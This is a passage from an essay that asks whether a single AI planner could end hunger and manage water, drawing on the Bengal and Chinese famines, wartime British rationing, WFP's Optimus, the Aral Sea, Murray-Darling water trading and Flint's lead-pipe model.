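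A planner's authority could lapse every two years unless the legislature voted to renew it, so doing nothing would end its power. The Roman Republic limited its emergency dictators to six months, and the rule held for centuries. The limit failed when Sulla and then Caesar had armies loyal to them personally, because nobody could make them leave.

The same problem makes a planner hard to remove. A legislature can vote to switch it off, but somebody has to deliver food and water the next morning. If shops hold five days of food and human managers need thirty days to take over, switching it off would cause a famine, and everyone would know that before the vote. Legislators might then renew a bad planner every two years, even if nobody threatened them.

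A thirty-day food reserve is fairly cheap. At half a kilo of cereal per person per day, a country of 10 million people needs 150,000 tonnes, which costs about $45 million at $300 a tonne, plus storage. The reserve must be in warehouses that the planner doesn't control. Water is harder because a city can't store a month's supply. The city would need pumps and valves that people can work by hand, and operators who practise doing so every year, because those skills could otherwise disappear within a generation.

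Governments have switched off smaller systems. Brojka mentions the Netherlands and other EU countries, where public bodies stopped using algorithms for allocating social aid after discovering that they discriminated. The rest of the state was still working, and the courts, newspapers and payment systems did not depend on the faulty algorithms. People could probably remove a planner that ran only food deliveries in the same way. If it also controlled electricity, communications, salaries and the police, they would need the cooperation of whoever controlled it. A planner would stay removable only if others controlled reserves, courts and some working alternatives. Its plan would then no longer cover everything, and it would need permission to take the reserve grain in a shortage.

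## Would a single planner end hunger quickly?

Giving half a kilo of cereal a day to each of the 645 million people whom FAO counts as hungry would take about 118 million tonnes a year. That is roughly 4 percent of the world's cereal harvest, and at $300 a tonne it would cost $35 billion before transport. The actual shortfall is smaller, because most hungry people already eat something. The world therefore has enough food. Whether a good planner could get it to hungry people within a year or two depends on why it doesn't reach them now.

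### Starving when there is food

The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child, argued that people usually starve because they lose their entitlement to food, meaning the food they can get by growing it, buying it, working for it or being given it. A rice farmer can eat the crop, but a barber has to buy rice with what he earns from haircuts. If the price of rice rises and the price of haircuts doesn't, the barber can starve in a district with plenty of rice. Sen's *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981) also counts claims on the state as entitlements, such as the food a person can get with a ration card.

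Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, from starvation and the epidemics that followed. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) calculated that Bengal, then a province of British India, had about 9 percent more rice and wheat per person in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the war had brought military construction and newly printed money, and the price of rice rose sharply. Near the town of Bolpur, a labourer's daily wage rose by about a third between December 1941 and May 1943, while rice rose to more than five times its earlier price, so a day's wage bought about 0.6 kilos of rice instead of 2.5.

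People who lived by selling something other than rice suffered most. Between January 1943 and May 1944, nearly 10 percent of fishing families and 5 percent of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with little more than 1 percent of peasants and sharecroppers. The authorities had also removed larger boats from much of the province in case the Japanese invaded, so many fishermen lost their livelihoods. In Calcutta, government-backed schemes guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants.

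Sen's supply figures are the weakest part of this account. A member of the official inquiry complained that nobody had any data on how much old rice people had stored. *Peter Bowbrick on Famine* argues that Sen's theory is physically impossible, since no group could eat enough extra to leave most of the population hungry. That is unfair to Sen, who also thought that farmers and traders were holding rice back in the hope of higher prices.

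The hoarding explanation also has problems. *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) describes how 2,850 officers searched homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah for two days in August 1943 and found very few hoards. Rice also stayed fairly expensive in early 1944, when hoarders should have been selling. Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortfall, of uncertain size, which the authorities could have managed in peacetime. This reading seems more convincing, and much of Sen's theory still holds under it, because a shortfall alone doesn't explain why fishermen starved and clerks in Calcutta didn't.

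The right remedy depends on which account is true. If Bengal had enough rice, cash would have let labourers buy it. If it didn't, cash alone would have raised the price and shifted the hunger to other people, so Bengal needed imports. A planner that didn't know which account was true should have sent both cash and food.

The war cabinet in London was a central planner of shipping, and its objective was to win the war. At the end of July 1943, Ó Gráda reports, it would offer no more than 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would wait in Colombo for instructions. Together these would have supplied a pound of grain a day to about 900,000 people for a year, in a province of some 60 million. In September the cabinet decided it could not divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest.

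### Famine and elections

In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) states that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He argues that famines are easy to prevent, because a government can restore people's incomes with a simple measure such as a public works programme, and that elections and hostile newspapers force a government to act. India had famines until the end of British rule but, on his account, none afterwards. In China, faulty policies went uncorrected for three years while millions died, because no opposition party or newspaper could criticise them.

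Research by Besley and Burgess on Indian states, cited by Ó Gráda, gives the mechanism some support. It found that disaster relief was more generous where more people read newspapers and where elections were a greater threat to politicians. The rule has possible exceptions. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, tests it against the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar, and other critics point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that these famines were not "substantial" or that the democracies were not "functioning", but if they define those words narrowly enough, no case could count against the rule. It is safer to say that elections and a free press make large famines much less likely.

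They do less to reduce chronic hunger. India has avoided another famine like the one in 1943, yet more than 100 million of its people are undernourished. Children who are always a little short of food don't make headlines the way a famine does.

Sen's argument concerns motive as much as information. Officials in Bengal were reporting "acute distress" by March 1943, months before the worst of the starvation. An AI planner might be able to use satellites and market prices to detect starvation in a district before newspapers reported it. But if its instructions ranked hunger below some other aim, it could have perfect information and still let people starve, and without a press or an opposition nobody could force a change in those instructions.

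### What keeps people hungry now

In 2025 about 266 million people in 47 countries and territories faced acute food insecurity, meaning hunger severe enough to need urgent action, according to FAO and WFP's *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026). WFP is the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. This is a different measure from the 645 million, which counts people who are short of calories over a whole year. The report groups countries by the main cause of their crisis:

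| Main cause in the country | Countries and territories | People in acute food insecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict and insecurity | 19 | 147.4 million |
| Extreme weather | 16 | 87.5 million |
| Economic shocks | 12 | 29.8 million |

The grouping is crude. Some of the 147 million would be hungry even in peacetime, and Yemen is counted under economic shocks although war has wrecked much of its economy. Still, conflict clearly matters more than any other single cause. The two-thirds figure in UN Geneva's *Two-thirds of global hunger concentrated in 10 conflict-hit countries* (2026) covers acute food insecurity, not all hunger.

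In 2025, the international system for classifying hunger crises confirmed famine in parts of Gaza and Sudan, the first time it had confirmed famine in two places in the same year. In Gaza, more than half a million people were in the system's worst category that summer. After the October ceasefire let in more food, the projection for 2026 was fewer than 2,000. Relief agencies had known all along where the hungry people were, but now more food could reach them.

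A planner has no authority over an army that blocks a road. If it did control the army, it would be one side in the war and might have its own reasons to keep food from the other side. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, writes in the report's foreword that hunger is increasingly a weapon of war, which would make some of it deliberate.

Blocked roads also make aid much more expensive. In South Sudan, where planes are the only way to reach some people, FAO and WFP put the cost of an airdrop at 70 times that of delivery by land. At that rate, sending a tenth of the food by air and the rest by road would cost almost eight times as much as sending it all by road. A ceasefire that opened the road would save far more than software that found the cheapest flight plan.

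Humanitarian funding for food, farming and nutrition in countries with food crises has also fallen, from $16.8 billion in 2022 to an estimated $6.9 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Five countries, including Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan, accounted for 44 percent of the most recent year's cut, and the number of people in acute food insecurity in those countries rose by about 6 million. The cuts probably explain only part of that rise, since war and drought hit some of the same places. The cuts also make the data a planner would use less complete. The count of 266 million is lower than the year before mainly because the report covers fewer countries, partly because there wasn't enough money or access to collect the data.

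Most chronically hungry people live outside famine zones and are too poor to eat well. A healthy diet cost an average of $4.28 per person per day in 2025, adjusted for differences in local prices, according to WFP USA's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026). The extreme poverty line is $3 a day, and someone living on that amount who spent it all on food could afford a healthy diet only if its price fell by 30 percent.

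A planner could try to lower that price, because 70 to 75 percent of what consumers pay for food covers storage, processing, transport and retail after the food leaves the farm. But even if it cut all those costs by a quarter, the diet would still cost about $3.50. FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, said in a talk that fruit and vegetables can cost more than twice as much in remote areas as in major cities, and he blamed bad roads, weak logistics and spoilage (United Nations, 2026). Better scheduling can reduce spoilage within a month, but roads and cold stores take years to build.

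Torero also warned against raising demand before supply. When quinoa became popular worldwide, Peruvian growers earned more but could no longer afford a diet as good as the quinoa they used to eat, and many became anaemic. A planner that measured success by farm income would have counted the boom as an improvement.

### China, 1959 to 1961

In the late 1950s, China's government tried to control food at least as completely as any government before it. It banned private trade and private stores of grain, fed villagers in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving away. Famine then killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in just over three years.

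In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day left after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. They estimate that 1,871 would have supported heavy work and healthy children, and that 804 would have prevented mass death. The lower figure is debatable, because there is limited evidence on how little food people can survive on, but even double that figure would be below the average. So the famine could only have happened if food was divided very unequally among villages.

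They then compared 19 provinces, which held 77 percent of the population, and found that in the famine years more people died where farmers grew more food per person. This pattern did not appear in other years. They estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and population because officials had exaggerated the figures at the time. They also checked the result against the 1990 census, in which counties with good grain land had unusually few survivors born around the famine.

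The explanation lies in how the state set its demands. It estimated each region's harvest in advance from past harvests, left the farmers roughly what they needed to work and took the rest. When the harvest failed, it still took the planned amount. An invented example, in kilos of grain per person per year, shows the effect:

| | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
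| State's share, fixed in advance | 210 | 60 |
| Planned food for farmers | 190 | 190 |
| Actual harvest, 30 percent lower | 280 | 175 |
| Food actually left | 70 | 115 |

The survival level of 804 calories a day is about 82 kilos of grain a year. People in the productive region fell below it, although they grew far more than their neighbours. If the two regions have equal populations, the planner could have saved everyone and still collected the same total. It would have taken 187.5 kilos per person from the first region and 82.5 from the second, leaving people in both with 92.5.

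Meng and colleagues estimate that this rule accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. The estimate is rough, but they also found that mortality rose with the gap between expected and actual harvests across the 1950s and 1960s. Better calculation might have saved millions of people in this famine. A planner with satellites could have seen the harvest failing and changed its demands within weeks, if it had some defence against farms that reported false losses to keep more grain.

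But the planner also caused this part of the famine, and it had removed the villagers' other ways to survive. The government did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. When it sent grain to the countryside in 1961, it used up 30 million tons of reserves, enough to keep more than 350 million people alive for a year at the study's survival level. Officials could have released much of it earlier without any new method of calculation.

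### Rationing in wartime Britain

Britain imported most of its food before the Second World War, and submarines then sank many of the ships carrying it. The Ministry of Food began rationing bacon, butter and sugar in January 1940 and later added meat, tea, cheese and other foods. By the end of the war, the ministry controlled most of the food supply, and nobody had starved.

Average intake fell from about 3,000 calories a day to 2,800 early in the war and had recovered by 1944. Poorer families ate better than before, helped by cheap or free milk for mothers and small children, school meals, and vitamins added to margarine. In England and Wales, infant deaths rose from 51 per thousand births in 1939 to 60 in 1941, then fell to 46 by 1945. Full employment and new antibacterial drugs contributed to the improvement alongside the ministry's policies.

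There is better evidence for one unplanned health benefit. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tadeja Gracner and colleagues compared people conceived shortly before and after sugar rationing ended in 1953. Those who had spent their earliest life under rationing were about 35 percent less likely to develop type 2 diabetes and 20 percent less likely to develop high blood pressure. The ministry had limited sugar because ships were scarce, not to prevent disease.

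The ministry needed little information to run the system. Each household registered with a shop, and the ministry supplied the shop according to its number of customers, so it needed a head count but no forecast of demand. Bread and potatoes were not rationed during the war, so a miner who needed more calories than a clerk could eat more of them.

From December 1941, the ministry gave everyone points to spend as they liked on tinned and many dry foods, where tastes differed more. If tinned salmon sold out, the ministry raised the number of points needed to buy a tin, and it lowered the number for foods that stayed on the shelf. This is very close to what Oskar Lange had proposed for his planning board. People still needed money, but subsidies kept basic foods cheap and nearly everybody had work.

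In China the cities and the export trade had a fixed claim on the grain and the villages got whatever was left, so any shortfall from the forecast reduced the villages' food. Britain guaranteed each person a ration, and the ministry had to cover any shortfall from its stocks or with more imports. A planner could do the same by making a minimum ration for every person a constraint that no other aim may override, but it would still need stocks or imports to cover shortfalls. Britain had North American grain, a navy to protect it and an American ally willing to defer payment, none of which Bengal could command in the same years.

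British politicians also answered to the people living under rationing. Parliament postponed the general election during the war but kept questioning ministers, and newspapers printed complaints. After the war, voters grew tired of rationing, which helped the Conservatives return to power in 1951. Rationing ended in 1954.

### What algorithms have done so far

WFP's planning tool, Optimus, solves a larger version of the depot-and-district problem. Koen Peters and colleagues describe it in *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (2021). It searches for the cheapest plan that supplies the required energy, protein and vitamins. The plan specifies which foods go into a ration, where to buy them, which ports, warehouses and roads to use each month, and whether to send food or give people money to buy it.

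Making these choices together can save money. Suppose beans cost $700 a tonne near a camp, while split peas with as much protein cost $500 a tonne abroad and $120 a tonne to ship. A buyer told to find beans won't consider the peas, and a nutritionist who chooses beans may not know what shipping costs. The model would switch to peas and save $80 a tonne, unless they would arrive too late or the port was full.

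In Iraq, Optimus cut the cost of WFP's operation by about 12 percent while meeting 98 percent of its nutritional targets. By 2021, WFP's analytical tools, including Optimus, had saved more than $150 million, which WFP estimated was enough to support two million people for a year. People at WFP choose the targets and decide whether to follow the plan, so these results are evidence only for using AI as an adviser.

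Finding the people who need help is a separate problem. In 2020, the government of Togo wanted to send cash quickly to poor people during the pandemic, but it had no register of who was poor. Emily Aiken and colleagues first used satellite images and survey data to identify the poorest districts. They then surveyed thousands of people by phone and trained a model to recognise poverty from patterns of phone use. The government used the model's estimates to choose recipients and paid them through their phones.

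In their *Nature* paper (2022), the phone method wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government was considering, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. It would have left out 9 to 35 percent more than methods that rely on a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. The phone method is useful in an emergency, but a government with a few years to prepare would do better to build a register. The phone method also can't find people without phones, who are often the poorest.

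An algorithm used to decide who gets food can wrongly take it away, as happened in the Indian state of Telangana. The state's Samagra Vedika system links people's records across government databases and flags those who seem too well off for subsidised food. One widow lost her rations because the system confused her late husband with a car owner who had a similar name, according to an investigation by the Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, published by Al Jazeera in January 2024.

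Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, many without notice, although the algorithm was not responsible for all of them. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations. By July, officials had reviewed 205,734 requests and found 15,471 of the households (about 7.5 percent) eligible. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the people who applied for a review were not a random sample.

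Even a small error rate affects many people at the scale of a whole society. A planner that wrongly excluded 1 percent of the world's 645 million hungry people would leave out about 6.5 million. Britain largely avoided this problem by giving rich and poor the same basic ration. That approach costs more but doesn't require anyone to prove they are poor, but Togo couldn't afford it. A government that can't afford to feed everyone can at least keep supplying food until a person has checked the algorithm's decision.

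Forecasts carry less of this risk, because farmers can ignore them. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts of the start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. The rains arrived early that year and then stalled for about three weeks. The forecasts had predicted the pause, and farmers who sow just before such a pause can lose their seed.

In phone surveys in two states afterwards, between 31 and 52 percent of farmers reported that they had changed their plans, mostly when they prepared the land or sowed. The surveys did not measure harvests or hunger. An earlier randomised trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues, in 250 villages in Telangana, gives stronger evidence that forecasts change behaviour. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted 22 percent less land. Farmers in both the surveys and the trial kept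 control of their farms.

### How much could change in a few years

An aid agency that cuts its cost per person by 12 percent, as WFP did in Iraq, can feed about 14 percent more people on the same budget. If donors restored food funding to its 2022 level, the agency could feed more than twice as many people at the same cost per person. Better planning is worth having at almost any budget, but it falls far short of making up for the recent funding cuts.

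A planner would probably reduce hunger fastest in droughts and sudden price rises where roads are open and shops still have food. It could spot these crises early, send cash where there was food to buy and grain where there wasn't, and keep people fed until the next harvest. About 117 million of the people in acute food insecurity live in countries where weather or economic shocks are the main cause. Some are hard to reach, but many need help for only a season or two. After better harvests in southern Africa, FAO and WFP expected the number in acute food insecurity to fall by 58 percent in Zimbabwe and 35 percent in Malawi between 2025 and 2026.

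An AI could greatly improve the timing of support to farmers. Food Security Portal's *Hunger not inevitable, FAO says as global hunger report shows progress* (2026) reports FAO's advice that farmers should get seed, fertiliser and credit before it is too late to change what they plant. A delivery that arrives two weeks after sowing costs as much as one on time but may be worth almost nothing that season.

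A planner would still need a source of money. Of the 33 countries that have appeared in every edition of the food crises report, 18 are low-income and only two are upper-middle-income. An AI in charge of Malawi could requisition every truck there but would still have only Malawi's resources. To draw on American or European wealth, a planner would need authority over those countries too, or their consent, which aid agencies already ask for. A world planner could requisition the 118 million tonnes of cereal. But that is about a quarter of all cereal traded between countries, so the planner would also have to keep the price from rising for other poor people who buy imported food.

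Chronic hunger would take longer to end, even with the money. Regular cash payments could raise what poor families eat within months if shops could restock, but families would need the payments until they earned more. A healthy diet for everyone would also depend on irrigation, roads and refrigeration, which take many years to build. In Sudan, a planner could have trucks loaded and routes worked out by the next morning, but roadblocks would still delay the trucks.

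## Would a single planner distribute water better?

A million people eat about 25 truckloads of cereal a day, at half a kilo each and 20 tonnes to a truck. They also need roughly 50 litres of water each a day for drinking, cooking and washing, which would fill 2,500 trucks. Only pipes and canals can move that much, so a planner has to end a water shortage by managing nearby rivers and aquifers, not by requisitioning trucks.

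Rivers are probably the best argument for having one planner. Suppose a unit of river water earns $50 on a cotton farm and is worth $200 to a town downstream. The farmer will still take the water, because he loses nothing when the town runs dry and the town can't withhold water from him in return. A planner in charge of the whole river would leave that unit for the town. It would keep shifting water until the last unit was worth the same in both places, apart from losses on the way. Economists call this value the shadow price of water.

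Hayek's objection is also weaker here than in most of the economy. Water is one product, like electricity, and a planner can physically measure many of the facts it needs. If a farmer understates how much water they pump, a gauge downstream will show the difference.

### What a water plan still needs

A lack of equipment is much of the reason 2.1 billion people don't have safely managed drinking water. People in a village above a good aquifer may still drink from a pond because they have no borehole or nobody to mend the pump. A city needs treatment plants and sewers as well as pipes.

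Cheap energy would help with drinking water much more than with farming. Desalinating seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so a 6-megawatt power station could supply a million people on a coast with 50 litres each a day. But a hectare of cotton can take 10,000 cubic metres in a season. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to desalinate that much would cost $3,000, usually more than the crop would sell for.

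Existing water rights are another obstacle. In much of the western United States, whoever first put the water to use has first claim in a drought, so an old hay farm may get its full share while a newer town goes short. A planner could easily calculate a better division, but carrying it out would mean taking a right the farmer paid for when buying the land, and either compensating the farmer or defending the decision in court.

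### Saving water and drying the river

Irrigation takes about 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw, so an obvious plan is to make farms waste less of it. Suppose a river brings 150 units of water to a farm. The farm withdraws 100, its crops consume 60, and the other 40 seep back to the river. The owner then installs drip irrigation, which delivers 90 percent of the water to the crops.

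| | Withdrawn | Consumed by crops | Returned to the river | Left for people downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 100 | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| After, with more land or thirstier crops | 100 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| After, with the same crops | 67 | 60 | 7 | 90 |

The upgrade saves water only if the farm's runoff used to go somewhere useless, such as the sea or a salt flat. If people downstream were already using the runoff, they end up with no more water than before, even if the owner plants nothing extra. If the owner uses the saved water to grow more, the basin gets drier even though the farm is more efficient.

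Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018) argue in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* that higher efficiency rarely makes more water available to others. They recommend a cap on extractions and careful water accounting for the whole basin. The accounting is essential because a cap of 100 units would not stop the harmful upgrade in the table, where the farm withdraws 100 units both before and after.

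Later evidence from Australia supports this. *The rebound effect on water extraction from subsidising irrigation infrastructure in Australia* (Wheeler et al., 2020) found that farmers who received subsidies for irrigation upgrades increased their water extraction by 21 to 28 percent relative to farmers who received none. Some may have applied because they already planned to expand, so the subsidies may not explain the whole difference.

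A planner for the whole basin could avoid this mistake, because satellites can now estimate how much water a field evaporates, but it would have to count consumption across the basin. If its objective were farm efficiency instead, it would choose the second row of the table and record that as an improvement.

### The Aral Sea

Soviet planners controlled the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, about as completely as anyone has controlled a large basin. They built 20,000 miles of canals, 45 dams and more than 80 reservoirs, according to *Grand Soviet Scheme for Sharing Water in Central Asia Is Foundering* (Wines, 2002). They succeeded in their aim of growing cotton in the desert.

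Soviet planners also knew that the Aral Sea would shrink. *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (Micklin, 1988) describes planning studies from the 1950s and 1960s that predicted it. A number of experts thought it a good trade, because a cubic metre of water earned far more on a field than in the sea. Some even thought it desirable for the sea to shrink to a salty remnant. According to *Sins of the Aral Sea* (Synnott, 2015), a famous Russian climatologist had called the sea a "useless evaporator", and water officials liked to repeat the phrase.

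The planners expected a hard crust of salt to form on the exposed seabed and keep it from blowing away. A few scientists warned of serious harm, but the planners ignored the warnings. No crust formed, and by the 1980s the wind was carrying an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year onto the surrounding land.

Between 1960 and 1987, irrigation in the basin grew from 5 million to about 7.6 million hectares, and the sea lost two thirds of its volume. The commercial fish catch fell from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to zero by the early 1980s, and some 60,000 fishing-related jobs disappeared. The smaller sea also moderated the climate less, so the growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta shortened by about ten days, and cotton plantations there had to switch to rice.

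Micklin cites an estimate that the region was losing 1.5 to 2 billion rubles a year, or roughly 580 to 770 rubles for every hectare of irrigation added since 1960. It is hard to say whether the extra cotton was worth more than these losses, because the state set the price of cotton. Some of the reported cotton was also never produced. In 1984 the Uzbek Communist Party's central committee complained of "report-padding" and persistent theft, according to United Nations University's *The technical system of cotton monoculture*.

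The planners also did not change course when the results came in. A commission warned in 1975 that the sea would eventually become a small, very salty reservoir. It forecast a sea level of 46.3 metres for 1990, assuming irrigation improvements that did not happen, and the actual level was 38 metres, EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* reports. Planners still kept adding cotton land well into the 1980s, according to *Asia’s Environments* (2021).

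Better technology did not stop the Aral Sea from shrinking. In the 1980s, Soviet agencies were introducing remote control of water for entire river basins, along with optimisation models for harvests. Farms in the Aral basin cut their withdrawals from 120 to 104 cubic kilometres a year between 1980 and 1987 while irrigating 17 percent more land. But Micklin thinks total consumption barely changed because less water drained back to the rivers, an example of the irrigation paradox.

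An AI might have predicted the salt storms, but the planners deliberately gave up the sea. Their objective put little weight on the fishing towns, and people there could not vote the planners out.

One advantage of central control was that it coordinated water and fuel supplies across republics. In Soviet times, mountainous Kyrgyzstan held water behind its dams through the winter and released it in summer for cotton farms downstream, and its neighbours sent it fuel in return. After 1991, five independent states shared the basin, and the neighbours began charging more for fuel. Kyrgyzstan so released more water in winter to generate electricity, which caused winter floods and summer shortages downstream. A single planner would handle this better, but only if all five governments agreed to obey it. They formed a joint water commission in 1992 but were still arguing about who owned the water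 when Synnott visited.

The most successful repair was local. In 2005, Kazakhstan used World Bank money to finish an eight-mile dam that holds the Syr Darya's water in the northern part of the Aral Sea. Fish returned faster than expected. The dam also kept that water from reaching the larger southern part, most of which lies in Uzbekistan.

### Trading water in the Murray-Darling basin

In Australia's Murray-Darling basin, farmers own shares of the water and can sell them. Each season the state governments announce how much water each share will yield, based on how much is in the dams. A farmer can use that season's water or sell it.

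In a hypothetical drought, a rice grower has 500 megalitres of water and would earn $150 per megalitre by planting. An almond grower whose trees are dying would lose $600 for each megalitre the orchard goes without. If the almond grower buys all the water at $400 per megalitre, the rice grower makes $125,000 more by leaving the field empty than by planting, and the almond grower is $100,000 better off. Nobody else needs to know what either crop is worth, which is what Hayek admired about prices.

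Water trades in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin average more than A$1.8 billion a year, according to the *Murray–Darling Basin water markets inquiry* (2021) by the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator. The inquiry found that trading substantially benefits farmers, and it found no evidence that investors had manipulated prices in the southern basin. But there were very few rules on traders' conduct and no specific agency to oversee traders, and poor information gave professional traders and large agribusinesses an advantage over ordinary farmers.

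The physical problem is harder to fix. If the almond orchard is far downstream, the river operator may have to release another 50 megalitres to cover evaporation on the way. If neither trader pays for that water, it comes out of everyone else's supply. Buyers may also want more water delivered in the same hot weeks than the river channel can carry. The ACCC found that trading rules did not always reflect these limits, which led to congestion and harmed the environment and other users.

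Among other reforms, it suggested exploring a market that coordinates trade with delivery, as American electricity grids already do. An AI could be very useful in such a market. Farmers would still make the bids, and the AI would work out which trades the river could deliver.

Trade can determine who uses the water, but governments have to decide how much to leave in the river. Under the Basin Plan, they agreed to recover 2,750 gigalitres a year for the environment, about a fifth of the water people were consuming, according to the Productivity Commission's *Murray-Darling Basin Plan* (2024). A central authority oversees the plan. SBS News' *Royal commission finds Murray-Darling Basin Authority 'acted unlawfully'* reports that a royal commission in South Australia found the authority had acted unlawfully when it "completely ignored" climate change projections. The authority could have avoided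 this mistake without an algorithm.

The University of Melbourne's *The Murray–Darling Basin Plan Evaluation is out* reports that the authority now says the rivers are healthier than they would have been without the plan. The authority is judging its own work, but the article mostly disputes what should come next, and calls for more local restoration of rivers and land.

The government still has to recover the last 45 gigalitres of a further 450-gigalitre target, and cotton growers object. Their association says a megalitre of water grows about A$1,000 worth of cotton (Kelly, 2026, *Cotton Australia sounds alarm over 45 GL water buyback*). If all 45 gigalitres would otherwise have gone to cotton, growers would lose about A$45 million in sales a year. The government pays the farmers who sell their water, but not the contractors and shops that depended on their crops.

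### Canals that farmers run themselves

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that share water without a market or a central planner. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers have taken turns with canal water for centuries. They elect the officials who run the canals, and a water court of farmers meets every Thursday to settle disputes. In a dry year each farmer can see whether the neighbours are taking more than their turn, so cheating is hard to hide.

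Ostrom and her colleagues later compared irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmer-run systems generally produced more food and got more water to the far end of the canal than government-run ones, although many of the farmers' dams were made only of stones, mud and brushwood.

Replacing those brushwood dams with concrete ones sometimes made water sharing worse. Floods wash out a brushwood dam every year, and farmers near the top of the canal need the others' labour to rebuild it, so they have a reason to leave some water for the farmers further down. They don't need that labour if the dam is concrete. An AI that opened and closed the gates could also make sharing worse, unless it guaranteed a share to the farmers at the far end.

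Ostrom also studied failures. Farmers struggled to cooperate in a large irrigation project in Sri Lanka, where the government had settled people who barely knew one another. In San Bernardino County, California, too many people with conflicting interests were pumping from the same groundwater, and they couldn't agree to stop depleting it. Local rules also mainly protect the group's members, and a town downstream may have no say in them. These cases suggest that farmers can often run a canal well, but a large river needs an authority above them to set limits and settle disputes between communities.

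### Finding lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014, a state-appointed manager running Flint, Michigan, switched the city to river water without proper corrosion control. Lead from old pipes got into the drinking water, and officials dismissed residents' complaints for well over a year. The city then had to replace the pipes that connect homes to the water main, but it didn't know which ones contained lead. According to *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020), the city's old records were wrong almost as often as they were right.

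*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that those three researchers had helped build to find the pipes. It combined the unreliable records with water tests and facts about each property, the most useful of which were age, value and location. A machine-learning program estimated the chance that each home had a dangerous pipe, made of lead or galvanized steel. A second statistical model then adjusted these estimates for the neighbourhood, relying more on the citywide pattern in places where crews had done little digging.

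Early crews had dug mostly where they expected lead, so a model trained only on their results would have overestimated how common it was elsewhere. The researchers therefore chose other homes for inspection, some at random and some to test uncertain predictions. A truck with a water jet and a vacuum hose could expose a pipe for about $250, a tenth of the cost of ordinary digging. The researchers fed each result back into the model to update the ranking. In tests on homes whose pipes were already known, the model identified 97 percent of the dangerous ones.

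By the end of 2017, workers in Flint had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or 70 percent, according to journalist Alexis Madrigal's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019). The model was not solely responsible for this result. Abernethy and colleagues write that it influenced replacements less than inspections, because choosing homes for replacement was politically harder.

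In 2018 a new contractor, the engineering firm AECOM, set the model aside. By mid-December, crews had dug at 10,531 properties and found dangerous pipes at only 1,567, or 15 percent. Webb and colleagues give a simple formula for what this costs. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found a safe one, so at a hit rate of *r* the cost of each replacement is

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/*r* − 1)

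At 70 percent this is about $6,300, and at 15 percent it is $22,000.

The hit rate would probably have fallen somewhat in any case, since the earlier crews had started in the worst areas. But plenty of lead remained where the model predicted it. In the Fifth Ward, crews dug at only 163 homes between January and August and found lead at 156. In the Second Ward, they dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46. They did not dig in one precinct where the model predicted a hit rate of 93 percent.

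The city did this partly because Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward, and the administration didn't want to tell any councillor that there was none in their district. Residents also complained when crews dug up a neighbour's pipe and skipped theirs, which the model often recommended. A map in BlueConduit (2022), a presentation by the company that grew out of the project, shows Flint homes with a 91 percent chance of a dangerous pipe next to homes with 12 or 14 percent. Inspectors using the vacuum trucks had also missed some lead, so the mayor insisted on full excavation. AECOM's manager said the firm had received only a rough map, but the researchers said they had offered a score for every address.

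Weaver has said that residents distrusted the government more than the model. This was reasonable after what officials had told them about the water. Residents also had a good statistical argument for checking the homes the model rated safe, although few people made it at the time. Flint eventually replaced about 11,600 lead lines. A model that missed 3 percent of them would leave roughly 350 homes with lead pipes if the city never checked those homes.

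But the city needed the ranking only to set which homes came first. A 2017 court settlement already entitled every resident to free replacement of a lead pipe, according to *Flint Finishes Lead Pipe Replacement in Historic Milestone* by NRDC, an environmental group that sued the city. The city could have followed the model and still promised to check everyone. It returned to the model in 2019, after the plaintiffs went back to court, and the hit rate recovered almost to its earlier level. A public map later let residents see the predictions for their own homes.

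Crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone of completed lead* (2026), from Michigan's environment department (EGLE). They had checked almost 32,000 properties, at a cost of roughly $140 million. A planner that could overrule the mayor would probably have removed more lead in 2018, but it would still have needed residents' permission for crews to enter their property. When the work was nearly finished in 2025, residents of 2,500 homes had declined or not replied, Bridge Michigan reported.

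### Leaks and reservoirs

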